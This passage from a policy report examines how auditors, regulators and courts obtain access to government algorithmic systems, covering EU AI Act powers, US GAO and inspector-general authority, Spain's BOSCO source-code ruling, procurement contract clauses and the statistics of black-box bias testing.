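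An organisation that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its authority can fine public bodies, as it does under the AI Act. An agency may worry more about an order to stop using the data than about a fine, since its model can't run without the data.

A data protection authority's inquiry must concern data protection, but that can include discrimination. The Dutch authority, for example, ruled against the Benefits department's use of nationality. A separate directive covers police work and leaves more of the authority's powers to national law.

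### GAO and inspectors general

GAO's right to records is in section 716 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code. Each federal agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, activities, organisation and finances, and GAO may inspect agency records to get it. If an agency holds back a record, the procedure is as follows:

1. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority and the reason for the inspection.
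2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, the Comptroller General can report this to the president, the Office of Management and Budget, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General can sue in the federal district court in Washington.

GAO must therefore wait at least 40 days before it can sue, in addition to the time it spent on informal requests. It cannot sue over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, or records that a statute requires the agency to withhold from GAO. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under certain exemptions in freedom-of-information law and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.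 One of these exemptions covers law enforcement records. An agency might try to use it to withhold a fraud-detection model, arguing that fraudsters could learn to avoid being flagged, but it would have to persuade the president or the budget director to sign the certification.

GAO has rarely gone to court for records. It sued Vice President Cheney in 2002 over the files of an energy task force, but the judge ruled that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue, and GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to state that GAO's authority to obtain records includes bringing lawsuits. That strengthens GAO's position, though a court could still doubt that the Constitution allows it to hear a dispute between two branches of government.

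GAO can subpoena a private company's records only if another law or an agreement gives it access. Procurement law gives it access under many negotiated contracts, but only to records that directly pertain to the contract. If an agency buys fraud scores as a service, the supplier could dispute whether its model's weights directly pertain to the contract. GAO recommends including an access clause in the contract, which would avoid this dispute.

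In 2016, Congress strengthened inspectors general's right to agency records by giving them access despite any other law, unless that law expressly names them and limits their access. The Justice Department had argued that laws protecting wiretap, grand jury and credit information allowed it to keep some records from its own inspector general. Inspectors general must also tell Congress in their half-yearly reports if the agency has resisted or delayed, which puts some pressure on an agency head who refuses access.

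Inspectors general can be more forceful with suppliers, because they can subpoena documents and electronic data and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The statute doesn't require them to try other means before demanding source code or model weights, so the Small Business Administration's inspector general could have demanded both from a supplier at the start of an audit if they were relevant. But most inspectors general can't compel outsiders to testify, so a supplier's engineer who understands the code could decline to explain it.

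### The powers compared

| Body | Trigger | What it can see | Does it reach suppliers? | Main limits | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority (EU) | A complaint, an incident or its own initiative | Documentation, data sets and test results; source code on two conditions | Yes | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later | Fines, or an order to withdraw the system |
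| Fundamental rights authority (EU) | A need connected with its mandate | Information and documents under the AI Act; involvement in tests | Through the market surveillance authority, or directly if national law allows | The Act gives it no express right to source code | Depends on national law |
| Data protection authority (EU) | A complaint or its own initiative | Personal data, premises, equipment and any other information it needs | Yes, if they handle personal data | The inquiry must concern data protection | Fines, or a ban on using the data |
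| GAO (US) | A request from Congress, a legal duty or its own initiative | Federal agency records | Only where a law or agreement gives access | Intelligence records and some others that the president or budget director certifies | A report to Congress, then a lawsuit |
| Inspector general (US) | A complaint, a request from Congress or its own initiative | Records available to the agency | Yes, by subpoena | Few can compel outsiders to testify | Agency: a report to its head and Congress. Supplier: a court order |

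The American statutes give no explicit right to order a technical test like the one in Article 77. An auditor can still run one with a working copy of the model and some claims data, but not with documents alone.

National audit offices in Europe depend on their own countries' laws for access. Claimants can sometimes get information through the courts, but researchers have no right of access under the AI Act. *Rule of Thumb* mentions Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act as a rare law that helps researchers, but it covers large online platforms and search engines.

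### An equality body asks about the fraud model

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and starts using a fraud model from an outside supplier in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun. People born abroad complain to the equality body that the agency keeps stopping their payments. The model is very probably high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier can't rely on the exception for preparatory work, because that exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring each claimant for fraud is profiling.

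The equality body first writes to the market surveillance authority to ask for the technical documentation, the agency's impact assessment on fundamental rights, any error rates for people born abroad, and the date of each change to the threshold. IHREC argued that under the original Article 77 a body shouldn't have to give extended reasons when asking for documents. The amended text doesn't add such a requirement, so a short explanation of why the body needs the documents should be enough. If national law allows it, the equality body also writes directly to the agency and asks it to keep its logs.

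The authority obtains the papers from the supplier and the agency. The papers give the model's overall accuracy as 94% but contain nothing about people born abroad. The equality body can ask for a test only if the documentation is insufficient to show whether anyone has broken the law. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", but IHREC suggests that it should include cases where error rates for protected groups are missing or the documents are too technical for the body to use.

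The equality body then sends a reasoned request for testing. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and with the equality body's "close involvement". Under draft EU guidance, this meant consulting the body on the test plan, sharing detailed results and having a contact person. IHREC wanted the body involved at every stage. The plan deserves the most attention. The equality body should ask for the test to measure how often the model flags honest people in each group, because a test of overall accuracy would only confirm the 94%.

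Suppose the authority runs the model on 10,000 past claims that investigators have confirmed as honest. The model flags 120 (6%) of the 2,000 claims from people born abroad and 160 (2%) of the other 8,000. Honest claimants born abroad are therefore three times as likely to be flagged. The equality body could then ask the agency to justify the difference, or go to court where national law allows it, without anyone having seen the code.

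The market surveillance authority may still want to know the cause, since the documentation states that the model doesn't use country of birth. Only the authority can request the code, though the equality body can urge it to. The authority tells the supplier that it needs the code to check whether the data meet the Act's requirements, and that testing has shown a difference but not its cause. The supplier objects that the code is secret, and the authority replies that Article 78 binds its officials to confidentiality. A specialist who reads the code finds that if a claimant has no previous address on file, the program fills the gap with a value common in confirmed fraud cases. People who recently moved from abroad often have no previous address in the country's records.

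The equality body may never see that code. The authority would more likely send a written explanation, which should be enough if it describes the missing-address rule. Code the authority holds is arguably "information" that it must share under the amended Article 77, especially as the same confidentiality rules bind both bodies, but this reading would let the equality body see the code without meeting the conditions in Article 74.

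The law sets no deadline in days for these steps. If the documents took two months, reading them another two, the test six and the code three, the process would last thirteen months. With the threshold at 80, the model flags about 1,500 honest people a year, so it would flag roughly 1,600 more during that time. The agency might also have deleted the logs for the first complaints, because the Act requires it to keep them for only six months. The amended Act lets the AI Office order a company to preserve data, but doesn't give national authorities the same explicit power.

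If the agency had started using the model in December 2026, the supplier and the agency could have until August 2030 to comply. The equality body would then do better to take the complaint to the data protection authority.

### Is the last resort too late?

Authorities have good reasons to ask for source code last. The code reveals little about how a trained model treats people, and in the example, testing revealed the unequal treatment without it. Suppliers have secrets worth protecting, and a leaked fraud model could help people commit fraud. Few authorities have the specialists needed to read someone else's code. Having to justify a request also makes an authority work out what it wants to know before it receives thousands of files.

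Testing reveals only the problems that appear in cases the tester thinks to try. If the authority had written its own test claims instead of using past ones, it might have given every invented claimant a previous address. The model would then have treated both groups alike, and the authority might have closed the case. Reading the code that prepares the data would have shown the authority which claims to test. Authorities also rely on documentation and data from the provider, which has the most reason to leave out awkward details.

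Trade policy may also have influenced the last-resort rule. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI’s source codes*, a news report, describes internal Commission documents that a law professor obtained under freedom-of-information rules. According to the report, the Commission restricted access to source code because of a digital trade agreement. If so, the rule could still be sensible, but the argument that lawmakers based it on what inspectors need would be weaker.

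The order seems reasonable for most trained models, but the lack of deadlines is a bigger problem. Thirteen months is a long time for someone whose benefits have stopped. An authority can save time by requesting the code after one careful but inconclusive test. It could also ask early for the thresholds and a description of how the program handles missing data, which a provider can supply without handing over its code.

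The last-resort rule fits simple systems badly. The code for a points table written by officials contains the whole decision logic, and an inspector could read it in an afternoon. But such a table probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A reviewer who wants to see the code has to use data protection law, an auditor's right to records or the courts.

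## Court rulings on secret code, and systems bought from suppliers

Two kinds of court case involve secret government code. In the first, someone asks an agency for the code and sues when it refuses. If they win, they get the code. In the second, someone challenges a decision, such as a dismissal or a refused benefit, and argues that it was unfair because no outsider could check it. If they win, the judge can cancel the decision or stop the agency from using the system, but the code stays secret.

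An agency that refuses access normally has to name an exception in freedom-of-information law, such as the ones for public security or intellectual property. Some judges uphold the refusal if the exception applies. Others also ask how much harm disclosure would do in the particular case, whether conditions or partial disclosure would prevent it, and whether the public interest in access outweighs any remaining harm. In Spain's BOSCO case, the lower courts took the first approach and the Supreme Court took the second.

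### What BOSCO decides

Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. The Spanish Supreme Court's judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), describes how a government program called BOSCO decides who gets it. An electricity company enters details of the applicant and the people they live with. BOSCO checks these against official records and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. Applicants who don't qualify aren't told why. They can complain to consumer services, but without knowing what BOSCO found.

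Programmers wrote BOSCO by translating the eligibility rules into code. It resembles a points table more than a trained fraud model, so its source code contains the whole decision logic.

About 2.4 million households had the discount before the government tightened the rules and made everyone register again. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the free software campaign group FSFE, reports that BOSCO then approved about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. Many eligible people may never have applied, so these figures don't show that BOSCO made mistakes. Individual complaints are better evidence. FSFE describes a retired widow whom BOSCO automatically rejected, although her status qualified her even if her income was above the general limit.

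Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid that investigates public bodies. In 2019 Civio revealed significant errors in BOSCO, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. It later told the Supreme Court that the program had refused widows who were eligible and had asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio wanted to see the code so that it could check for other errors.

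### Seven years of refusals

In September 2018, Civio asked the energy ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code then in use, and any other document that would explain how BOSCO worked.

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | The ministry | No answer, which counts as a refusal |
| February 2019 | The national transparency council | The ministry must release the documents but not the code |
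| December 2021 | A central administrative court | No code |
| April 2024 | The National High Court | No code |
| September 2025 | The Supreme Court | The ministry must hand over the code |

The ministry told the transparency council that source code wasn't public information, that releasing it would endanger security, and that others could copy the program. The council found that the ministry had given no real argument about security, but it accepted its intellectual property argument.

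Two expert reports supported the security argument when it came up again in court. A government IT official warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws. They might then read applicants' records, which include disabilities and whether someone is a victim of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a Spanish cybersecurity agency, reported that revealing source code makes the flaws in any application more serious. Both lower courts accepted these warnings.

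The administrative court also thought that Civio already had what it needed. The ministry had handed over a functional analysis, which describes what BOSCO does and how, and a list of test cases with the expected result for each. But a program can fail to follow a correct specification. For example, a specification might list widows as a separate group with no income limit, while the code checks income first and rejects anyone whose income is too high. The test cases would reveal this error only if they included a widow with a high income.

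### How the Supreme Court weighed the arguments

The Tribunal Supremo agreed with the government that copyright protects BOSCO. It rejected Civio's argument that the code was in effect an official decision, which Spanish copyright law does not protect. Under Spain's transparency law, however, an agency can rely on intellectual property only where that is justified and proportionate, so the court still had to weigh the competing interests. It held that a mere risk of someone exploiting the program without permission was not enough. Copyright mainly lets creators earn a return on their work, which the court thought mattered much less for a program the state had made for its own public duties.

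On security, the court could not reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure creates a risk of attack, but it could decide what followed from that finding. The Cryptologic Centre had described a risk that applies to all software. If that risk were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code, and the legislature had not created such an absolute exception. The court also noted that the code contains no applicants' data. Disclosure might even improve security, since officials would take more care and outsiders could report flaws. Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

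Several facts favoured access. BOSCO makes decisions automatically, without giving reasons, and it affects people who may struggle to pay for electricity. Any error in it would recur across many applications. The court added that no independent authority checked whether such programs worked properly. BOSCO may still lack such a check after the AI Act's main duties begin, because the Act probably doesn't cover a rule-based program like this.

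The court concluded that a functional explanation was not enough, because only the code could show exactly whether BOSCO's instructions matched the law.

The court's general principle of "algorithmic transparency" applies to any program that public bodies use and that affects citizens. Civio wrote that the ruling itself now applies this widely, but the court held only that the principle may sometimes require access to source code, and judges still have to weigh the interests in each case. An agency could argue that its case is quite different if it bought its model from a company, has an official check each result and gives claimants reasons. The ruling binds only Spanish authorities. It cites the right of access to documents, which is set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but that right concerns the EU's own institutions.

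### After the judgment

By the end of 2025 the ministry had still not delivered the code, and Civio listed enforcing the ruling among its aims for 2026. It is unclear whether the ministry handed over the code in 2026. Such delays are common in Spain, where Civio counted 1,266 transparency rulings that public bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025.

The Supreme Court suggested, but did not impose, conditions that could reduce the risk of misuse, such as a ban on distributing the code, a signed promise to use it only for limited purposes, or a duty of confidentiality. A strict duty of confidentiality would fit badly with Civio's purpose. Civio could probably report that BOSCO rejects eligible widows, but it might not be able to publish the lines of code that prove it, and the ministry could deny the error.

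The delay also matters because programs change. Civio asked for the version in use in 2018. If the ministry provides only the current version, Civio can check today's decisions but may not be able to explain why BOSCO rejected someone seven or eight years ago.

Other Spanish authorities have continued to refuse similar requests. Galicia's regional government uses an AI system to match unemployed people with job offers, and Civio has gone to the regional high court to obtain the model. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government and the regional transparency commission argued that disclosure would cost them their "return on investment" and cause unspecified security problems. The security argument looks weak after the BOSCO ruling if they can't say what the problems are. The investment argument is a better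 test of the ruling, because the Supreme Court relied partly on BOSCO being outside the commercial market.

Vink (2026) reports in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing more requests citing the judgment, including some for algorithms in social security and public employment services.

### Rulings in other courts

Judges elsewhere have dealt with secrecy in very different ways:

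| Case | What the system did | Why it was secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Council of State, 2019 | Assigned teachers to posts | Suppliers' confidentiality | Authorities must be able to explain the program fully to judges and to the people affected |
| France, Parcoursup, 2019 and 2020 | Helped universities rank applicants | Secrecy of admissions panels | Universities must publish their criteria but not their code |
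| Netherlands, SyRI, 2020 | Searched linked government data for signs of fraud | Fear that people would change their behaviour | The court struck down the legal basis for the system |
| United States, Houston teachers, 2017 | Scored teachers using pupils' test results | Supplier's trade secrets | The judge let the teachers' claim go ahead, and the school district settled |
| EU Court of Justice, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | Scored people's credit | Company's trade secrets | An authority or court must see the disputed information and weigh the interests |

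The Italian teachers complained that the education ministry's program had sent them to distant provinces while colleagues with lower rankings got better posts. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the program's formula as a legal rule in mathematical form, so judges must be able to examine who wrote it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritizes and which data it uses. In December 2019 the court added that companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency this requires. The December ruling goes further than the one in BOSCO, where the state owned the program.

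The French government published the code of Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions, but many universities ranked applicants with their own formulas, which stayed secret. A students' union won access to one university's formula in a local court in February 2019, but the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned the decision that June. It held that the law entitled only applicants to this information, and only about their own cases. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the law but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and to disclose how far they had used algorithms. An outsider can therefore learn that a university considers mathematics grades and a personal statement, but not necessarily how much each counts.

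The SyRI case shows how secrecy can prevent a court from establishing how a government system works. SyRI linked personal data from several Dutch authorities and produced reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups suspected that it used self-learning methods, while the government described it as a fairly simple comparison of data. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the District Court of The Hague could not tell who was right. It ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government did not appeal.

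Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The district didn't check the scores itself. An expert for the teachers saw much more of the software than a teacher could, and still could not reproduce the scores. The district said that correcting one teacher's score would require rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. The judge let SAS keep its trade secrets. He reasoned that if a public employer bases serious decisions on secret algorithms that deny people a fair process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district later agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

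The EU case began when an Austrian woman could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. Under the GDPR, a person affected by such a decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, how it actually used their data. The company may be able to do this by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by just sending a complicated formula.

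The authority or court that weighs a trade-secret claim must see the disputed information, and national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. The judgment covers public bodies that make automated decisions as well as companies. Spain's data protection agency classed BOSCO's decisions as automated in 2024, so a rejected applicant should be able to demand an explanation of their own case. An organisation like Civio can't use this right to check the whole program.

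When someone sues for access to a program's code, delay helps an agency that wants to keep the code secret. BOSCO, for example, kept deciding applications throughout the seven years of litigation. But when someone challenges the system itself, secrecy can hurt the agency, because it may be unable to defend a program that it won't let the judge examine.

### Gaming, attacks and suppliers' investment

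The Dutch government was concerned that people would game SyRI by learning what it checked for and changing their behaviour to avoid it. How serious this risk is depends on the input. Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model adds points when two claims share a phone number. A fraudster who knew this could buy a second SIM card for a few euros. If the model instead adds points when declared income is lower than the tax records show, the easiest way to avoid them is to declare the right income, which is what the agency wants.

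Gaming was hardly an issue with BOSCO, because the eligibility rules were already public and people can't pass as widowed pensioners if the program checks official records. There is more reason to keep parts of a fraud model secret, but an agency could publish the list of inputs and keep the thresholds and weights confidential. It could also select some claims at random, so that nobody can be sure of avoiding a check. The risk of gaming is the weakest argument for withholding a model from judges and auditors, because they can examine it without claimants seeing it.

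Publishing code does create a risk of attack, and the Spanish Supreme Court's reply to that risk is a little optimistic. Outside experts will find flaws only if they read the code, and few may volunteer to read a program for electricity discounts. The ministry would also have to fix the flaws they found. But an agency can reduce the risk by removing passwords and server addresses and repairing known flaws before it releases the code.

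It can also release only part of the program. As an alternative to full access, Civio asked for just the part of BOSCO that decides who qualifies, which would have let it check the rules without seeing, for example, how the program connects to tax records. The ministry said partial access was impossible, and the first court refused to consider the request because Civio had made it too late. Since the Supreme Court ordered access to all the code, it didn't have to decide whether the eligibility rules would have been enough.

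Suppliers have a stronger case for secrecy than the Spanish state had. A company that spent years building a model could lose customers if a competitor copied it. This is a good reason to keep the model from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling sensibly has a neutral authority or court examine the secret before deciding who else may see it. That authority or court must be able to understand the material, and a judge who receives a file of model weights may need an expert to test it.

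The Italian position, that suppliers accept transparency when they work for the state, is fairest to suppliers who know this in advance, because they can decide whether to bid and what to charge. If the agency promised secrecy in the contract, disclosure may still be right, but the supplier has more reason to complain. Agencies can avoid much of this conflict by settling, before they buy a system, who may inspect it.

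### What an agency never obtained

A court can order an agency to hand over code only if the agency has it or can get it. Many agencies know little about the systems they buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Brauneis and Goodman requested records from 42 US agencies and found that governments consistently lacked basic information, such as a system's training data or inputs. The Dutch office that uses the passport-photo software had the same problem.

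Sometimes the supplier doesn't have the model either, because it builds on another company's technology. El Salto's *Casi la mitad de los algoritmos del Gobierno Vasco usan Microsoft* (2026) reports that 8 of the 17 systems in the Basque government's official catalogue use Microsoft or OpenAI, and that none of the 17 has a documented audit. A contract with a local software firm won't by itself let a reviewer inspect OpenAI's model.

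GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined how US agencies buy AI. It covered 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five described difficulties with data rights, contract terms and testing, though the 13 purchases can't show how common these problems are across the government.

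Data rights determine what an agency may do with the data, software and results it pays for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses damage after disasters, but could not share its outputs with other federal bodies or the states because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it signed the contract. An external reviewer could face the same obstacle if a contract limited who may see a model's scores.

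Testing rights let an agency, or someone it chooses, check a system after buying it. FEMA bought a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters, using an existing contract to meet its deadlines. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, so the agency could not require the supplier to run tests after the purchase to improve the tool. An auditor who asked for the results of such tests might find none.

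Update notices tell the agency that the supplier is about to change the system. They matter because agencies often buy AI as a service that runs on the supplier's computers, as in most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth, and the supplier may be able to replace the model overnight. If the benefits agency's supplier does this in June, an auditor who arrives in September may have no way to reproduce a decision from March.

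Suppliers can also add AI features that an agency did not request. When GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, for example, the supplier included a customer service chatbot. GAO warns that when a supplier introduces AI and the contract has no terms for it, the agency runs a greater risk of problems such as a model becoming less reliable over time. An oversight board that reviews only purchases labelled as AI could miss such a chatbot.

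Part of the difficulty is a shortage of expertise. Officials at Veterans Affairs said they struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier of software that helps decide claims, and that the department's standard contract language for AI was out of date. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to analyse imagery, started without well-defined requirements because officials wanted the technology quickly. They later could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables that the contracts had not clearly specified.

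The Office of Management and Budget addressed many of these problems in a 2025 memorandum on buying AI, a companion to its memorandum on using AI. The office tells agencies to include contract terms on intellectual property, government data, privacy, testing and dependence on a single supplier. It also says that when agencies run independent evaluations, they should use data that the supplier can't see and that resembles the data in actual use. This is good advice, because a supplier that has seen the test cases can tune the model to pass them.

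None of the four agencies systematically collected and shared lessons from their AI purchases. GAO recommended that they do so, and all four agreed. Sharing lessons could help the next buyer avoid FEMA's mistakes, but it won't add rights to contracts that agencies have already signed.

### Suppliers' descriptions of their own systems

Some governments ask suppliers to describe their systems instead of demanding access. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly US state and local governments, has a form called the AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public organisations have used the form.

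Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. The public bodies wanted information to help them assess risks and decide what to buy. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. Many answers lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that buyers would need.

Suppliers had reasons to be vague. They worried about legal risk and competitors, weren't sure how readers would interpret their answers, and gained little from adding detail. The coalition publishes completed forms in a registry, so a rival's sales team could read an honest account of a system's weaknesses. The coalition's internal reviews mainly check that the form is complete, not that the answers are accurate.

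The suppliers in the interviews were all small or medium-sized, with no more than 200 employees. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about large technology companies, which have more lawyers and probably more bargaining power. The forms came only from suppliers willing to complete one, so the least open companies may not have taken part.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that a form can start a useful conversation between a buyer and a supplier. They don't recommend abandoning the forms, but suggest following them with tests, direct questions or an outside evaluation. A reviewer can use a completed form in much the same way. If the supplier of a fraud model writes that it "regularly tests for bias", the reviewer can ask for the date, data and results of the last test.

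### Contract clauses that give reviewers access

To be useful to outsiders, a contract has to do more than protect the agency. The agency's own right to test a system might not extend to an auditor, and a confidentiality clause might even forbid the agency to show the auditor its results. These clauses would cover most of what an external reviewer needs:

| Clause | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Named reviewers | Audit offices, inspectors general, regulators, courts and their experts can inspect the system, under a duty of confidentiality |
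| Parts of the system | Reviewers can examine the code, weights, thresholds, prompts and the steps that prepare the data, in a secure setting if necessary |
| Testing | Reviewers can run their own cases without telling the supplier what they contain, and can publish the results |
| Logs | The agency owns the record of each decision and can export it in a usable format |
| Old versions | The supplier keeps every version that affected a decision until the time for appeals and audits has passed |
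| Updates | The supplier gives notice before changing the model, and new AI features stay off until the agency approves them |
| Explanations | The supplier provides an engineer who can answer reviewers' questions |
| Subcontractors | The same duties apply to companies whose models or data the supplier uses |
| Trade secrets | The supplier lists its secrets when it signs, with reasons, and can't add general claims later |
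| End of contract | Access continues after the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business |

The clauses on named reviewers and explanations would help GAO and US inspectors general, whose legal powers over suppliers are limited. The clause on keeping old versions may be the easiest to overlook, because nobody needs those versions until someone appeals.

Not every agency can get such terms. A small city that buys an ordinary subscription from a large technology company will probably have to accept the company's standard contract. Buying jointly with other agencies would help. GSA has negotiated agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across the US government, and officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that government-wide standard language would help them hold suppliers accountable for information security. But if a shared contract lacks testing rights, every agency that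 uses it goes without them, as FEMA found.

Access also costs money, because suppliers will charge for storing old versions and for their engineers' time. The expense is easier to justify for a model that can stop someone's benefits than for one that sorts internal emails. If a supplier refuses access at any price, the agency can still buy the system for work like sorting emails, where people are unlikely to need to challenge the result.

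## What a reviewer can find at each level of access

A reviewer with a contractual or statutory right to inspect a system still has to decide what to ask for. A few thousand results will show whether the benefits agency's fraud model flags some groups more often than others, but not why it flagged a particular claimant. Asking for everything takes longer and gives the supplier more to object to. Under the AI Act, EU authorities can demand source code only after other checks have proved insufficient.

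Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into four kinds:

- Black-box access lets a reviewer submit inputs and see outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal calculations, and lets the reviewer retrain it.
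- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as documents, source code and training data.

Each kind of material answers different questions:

| What the reviewer has | What it can answer | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Who approved the system, for what purpose and after which tests | Whether the system works as described |
| Source code | How a rule-based program decides; how developers trained a model | How a trained model scores anyone |
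| Black-box queries | How often the model flags each group, and whether changing one fact changes the result | Causes, and failures on inputs that nobody tried |
| Scores and probabilities | How close each case came to the threshold | Why the case got that score |
| White-box access | Which inputs and internal steps produced a score | Where the data came from, and what officials did with the score |
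| Training data | Whom the model learned from, and who was missing | How the model treats people now |
| Logs | What happened to real claimants | How the model would treat people unlike them |

### Source code for rules and for trained models

Suppose officials at the benefits agency write a points table. A claim gets 30 points if its phone number appears on another claim, 25 if the claimant moved in the past three months, and 20 if the rent is above the local average. An official checks every claim with 50 points or more. The program that applies this table might be twenty lines long, and a reviewer who read it could work out anyone's points by hand. A claimant who has just moved and pays above-average rent should get 45 points and avoid a check. If a programming error counts the move twice, the claimant gets 70, and the reviewer can see the error in the code. Spain's BOSCO is a program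 of this kind.

The code behind a trained model, by contrast, might load a file of past investigations, build 500 decision trees from them and save the result. The saved file contains whatever separates a score of 40 from a score of 85. If the agency ran the same code on another year's investigations, it would get a different model.

The code is still useful for checking what happens before and after the scoring, such as how the program fills in a missing address. A reviewer may learn which tests the developers wrote. But reading the code of even the simplest program won't show whether staff entered the right rent or whether the agency is running the version it handed over.

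### How many cases a black-box test needs

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an audit needs at least black-box access to be informative. The system's outputs are evidence about the system itself rather than about somebody's description of it. Cen and Alur also say the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the agency connects the auditor to the system in use and passes on its outputs unaltered.

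An auditor with this access can submit the same claim twice with a single fact changed, such as the claimant's country of birth. This needs few cases and shows whether the model uses that fact directly, but not whether it infers the fact from other information. The auditor can also run many realistic claims and compare flag rates between groups. This detects differences that arise either way, but needs a much larger sample.

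Suppose the model really flags 10% of claims from one group and 13% from another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power. The auditor also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions* gives the formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

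The two flag rates are p₁ and p₂. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the rates above:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.03²

n = 7.84 × 0.2031 ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

The auditor therefore needs about 3,540 cases in total. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives about 1,774 per group, so the choice of formula hardly matters. The size of the difference matters a great deal:

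| True flag rates | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 13% | About 1,770 |
| 2% and 3% | About 3,820 |
| 10% and 11.5% | About 6,680 |

For this test, the auditor needs only each claimant's group and whether the model flagged the claim, not the code, weights or documents. An agency that handles 100,000 claims a year could supply enough cases for most large groups. But it might have only 300 claimants who speak a particular language. The auditor could then detect only a large difference, unless they combined data from several years, during which the model may have changed.

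A difference in flag rates doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may break the rules more often. To compare only honest claimants, as the equality body's test does, the auditor needs enough honest claims from each group and the results of investigations into them. The model's outputs don't include those results.

Queries are also a poor way to find rare failures. If a model had 315 inputs and each could take only two values, the number of possible claims would have 95 digits, so any test would cover only a tiny fraction of them.

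### Scores, probabilities and the inside of the model

An auditor who sees scores as well as flags can find problems that haven't affected anyone yet. Suppose the fraud model flags 2% of claims in each of two groups when the threshold is 80. An auditor who sees only the flags would find equal treatment. But 3% of claims in the first group and 8% in the second score between 70 and 80. If the agency lowers the threshold to 70, it will flag 5% of the first group's claims and 10% of the second's.

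Scores also make it easier to test the effect of a single fact. Changing a claimant's birthplace might raise the score from 62 to 71, which an auditor who saw only flags would miss. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the probability it gives to each word. An auditor who sees only these numbers can't tell how the model produced them.

White-box access can help with that, but how much depends on the type of model. In a model made of decision trees, a reviewer can follow a claim through every tree and list the questions that determined its score. A neural network calculates its answer in stages, and those between the input and the output are called hidden layers. They consist of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them, so reviewers need tools to do it.

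One such tool is a second, smaller model that predicts a fact from the hidden layers of the first. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If the smaller model can't predict whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is fairly good evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt in this way. An auditor could use the same method to look for country of birth in a fraud model. If the smaller model could predict it, the information would be available to the fraud model, but the auditor would still have to show that it affected the scores.

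White-box access also lets reviewers calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, so they can search for failures far more efficiently than by trial and error. They can retrain a language model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that the developers suppressed comes back. Neither technique reveals how the agency chose its training cases, or whether officials read the file before they acted on a flag.

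### Training data and logs

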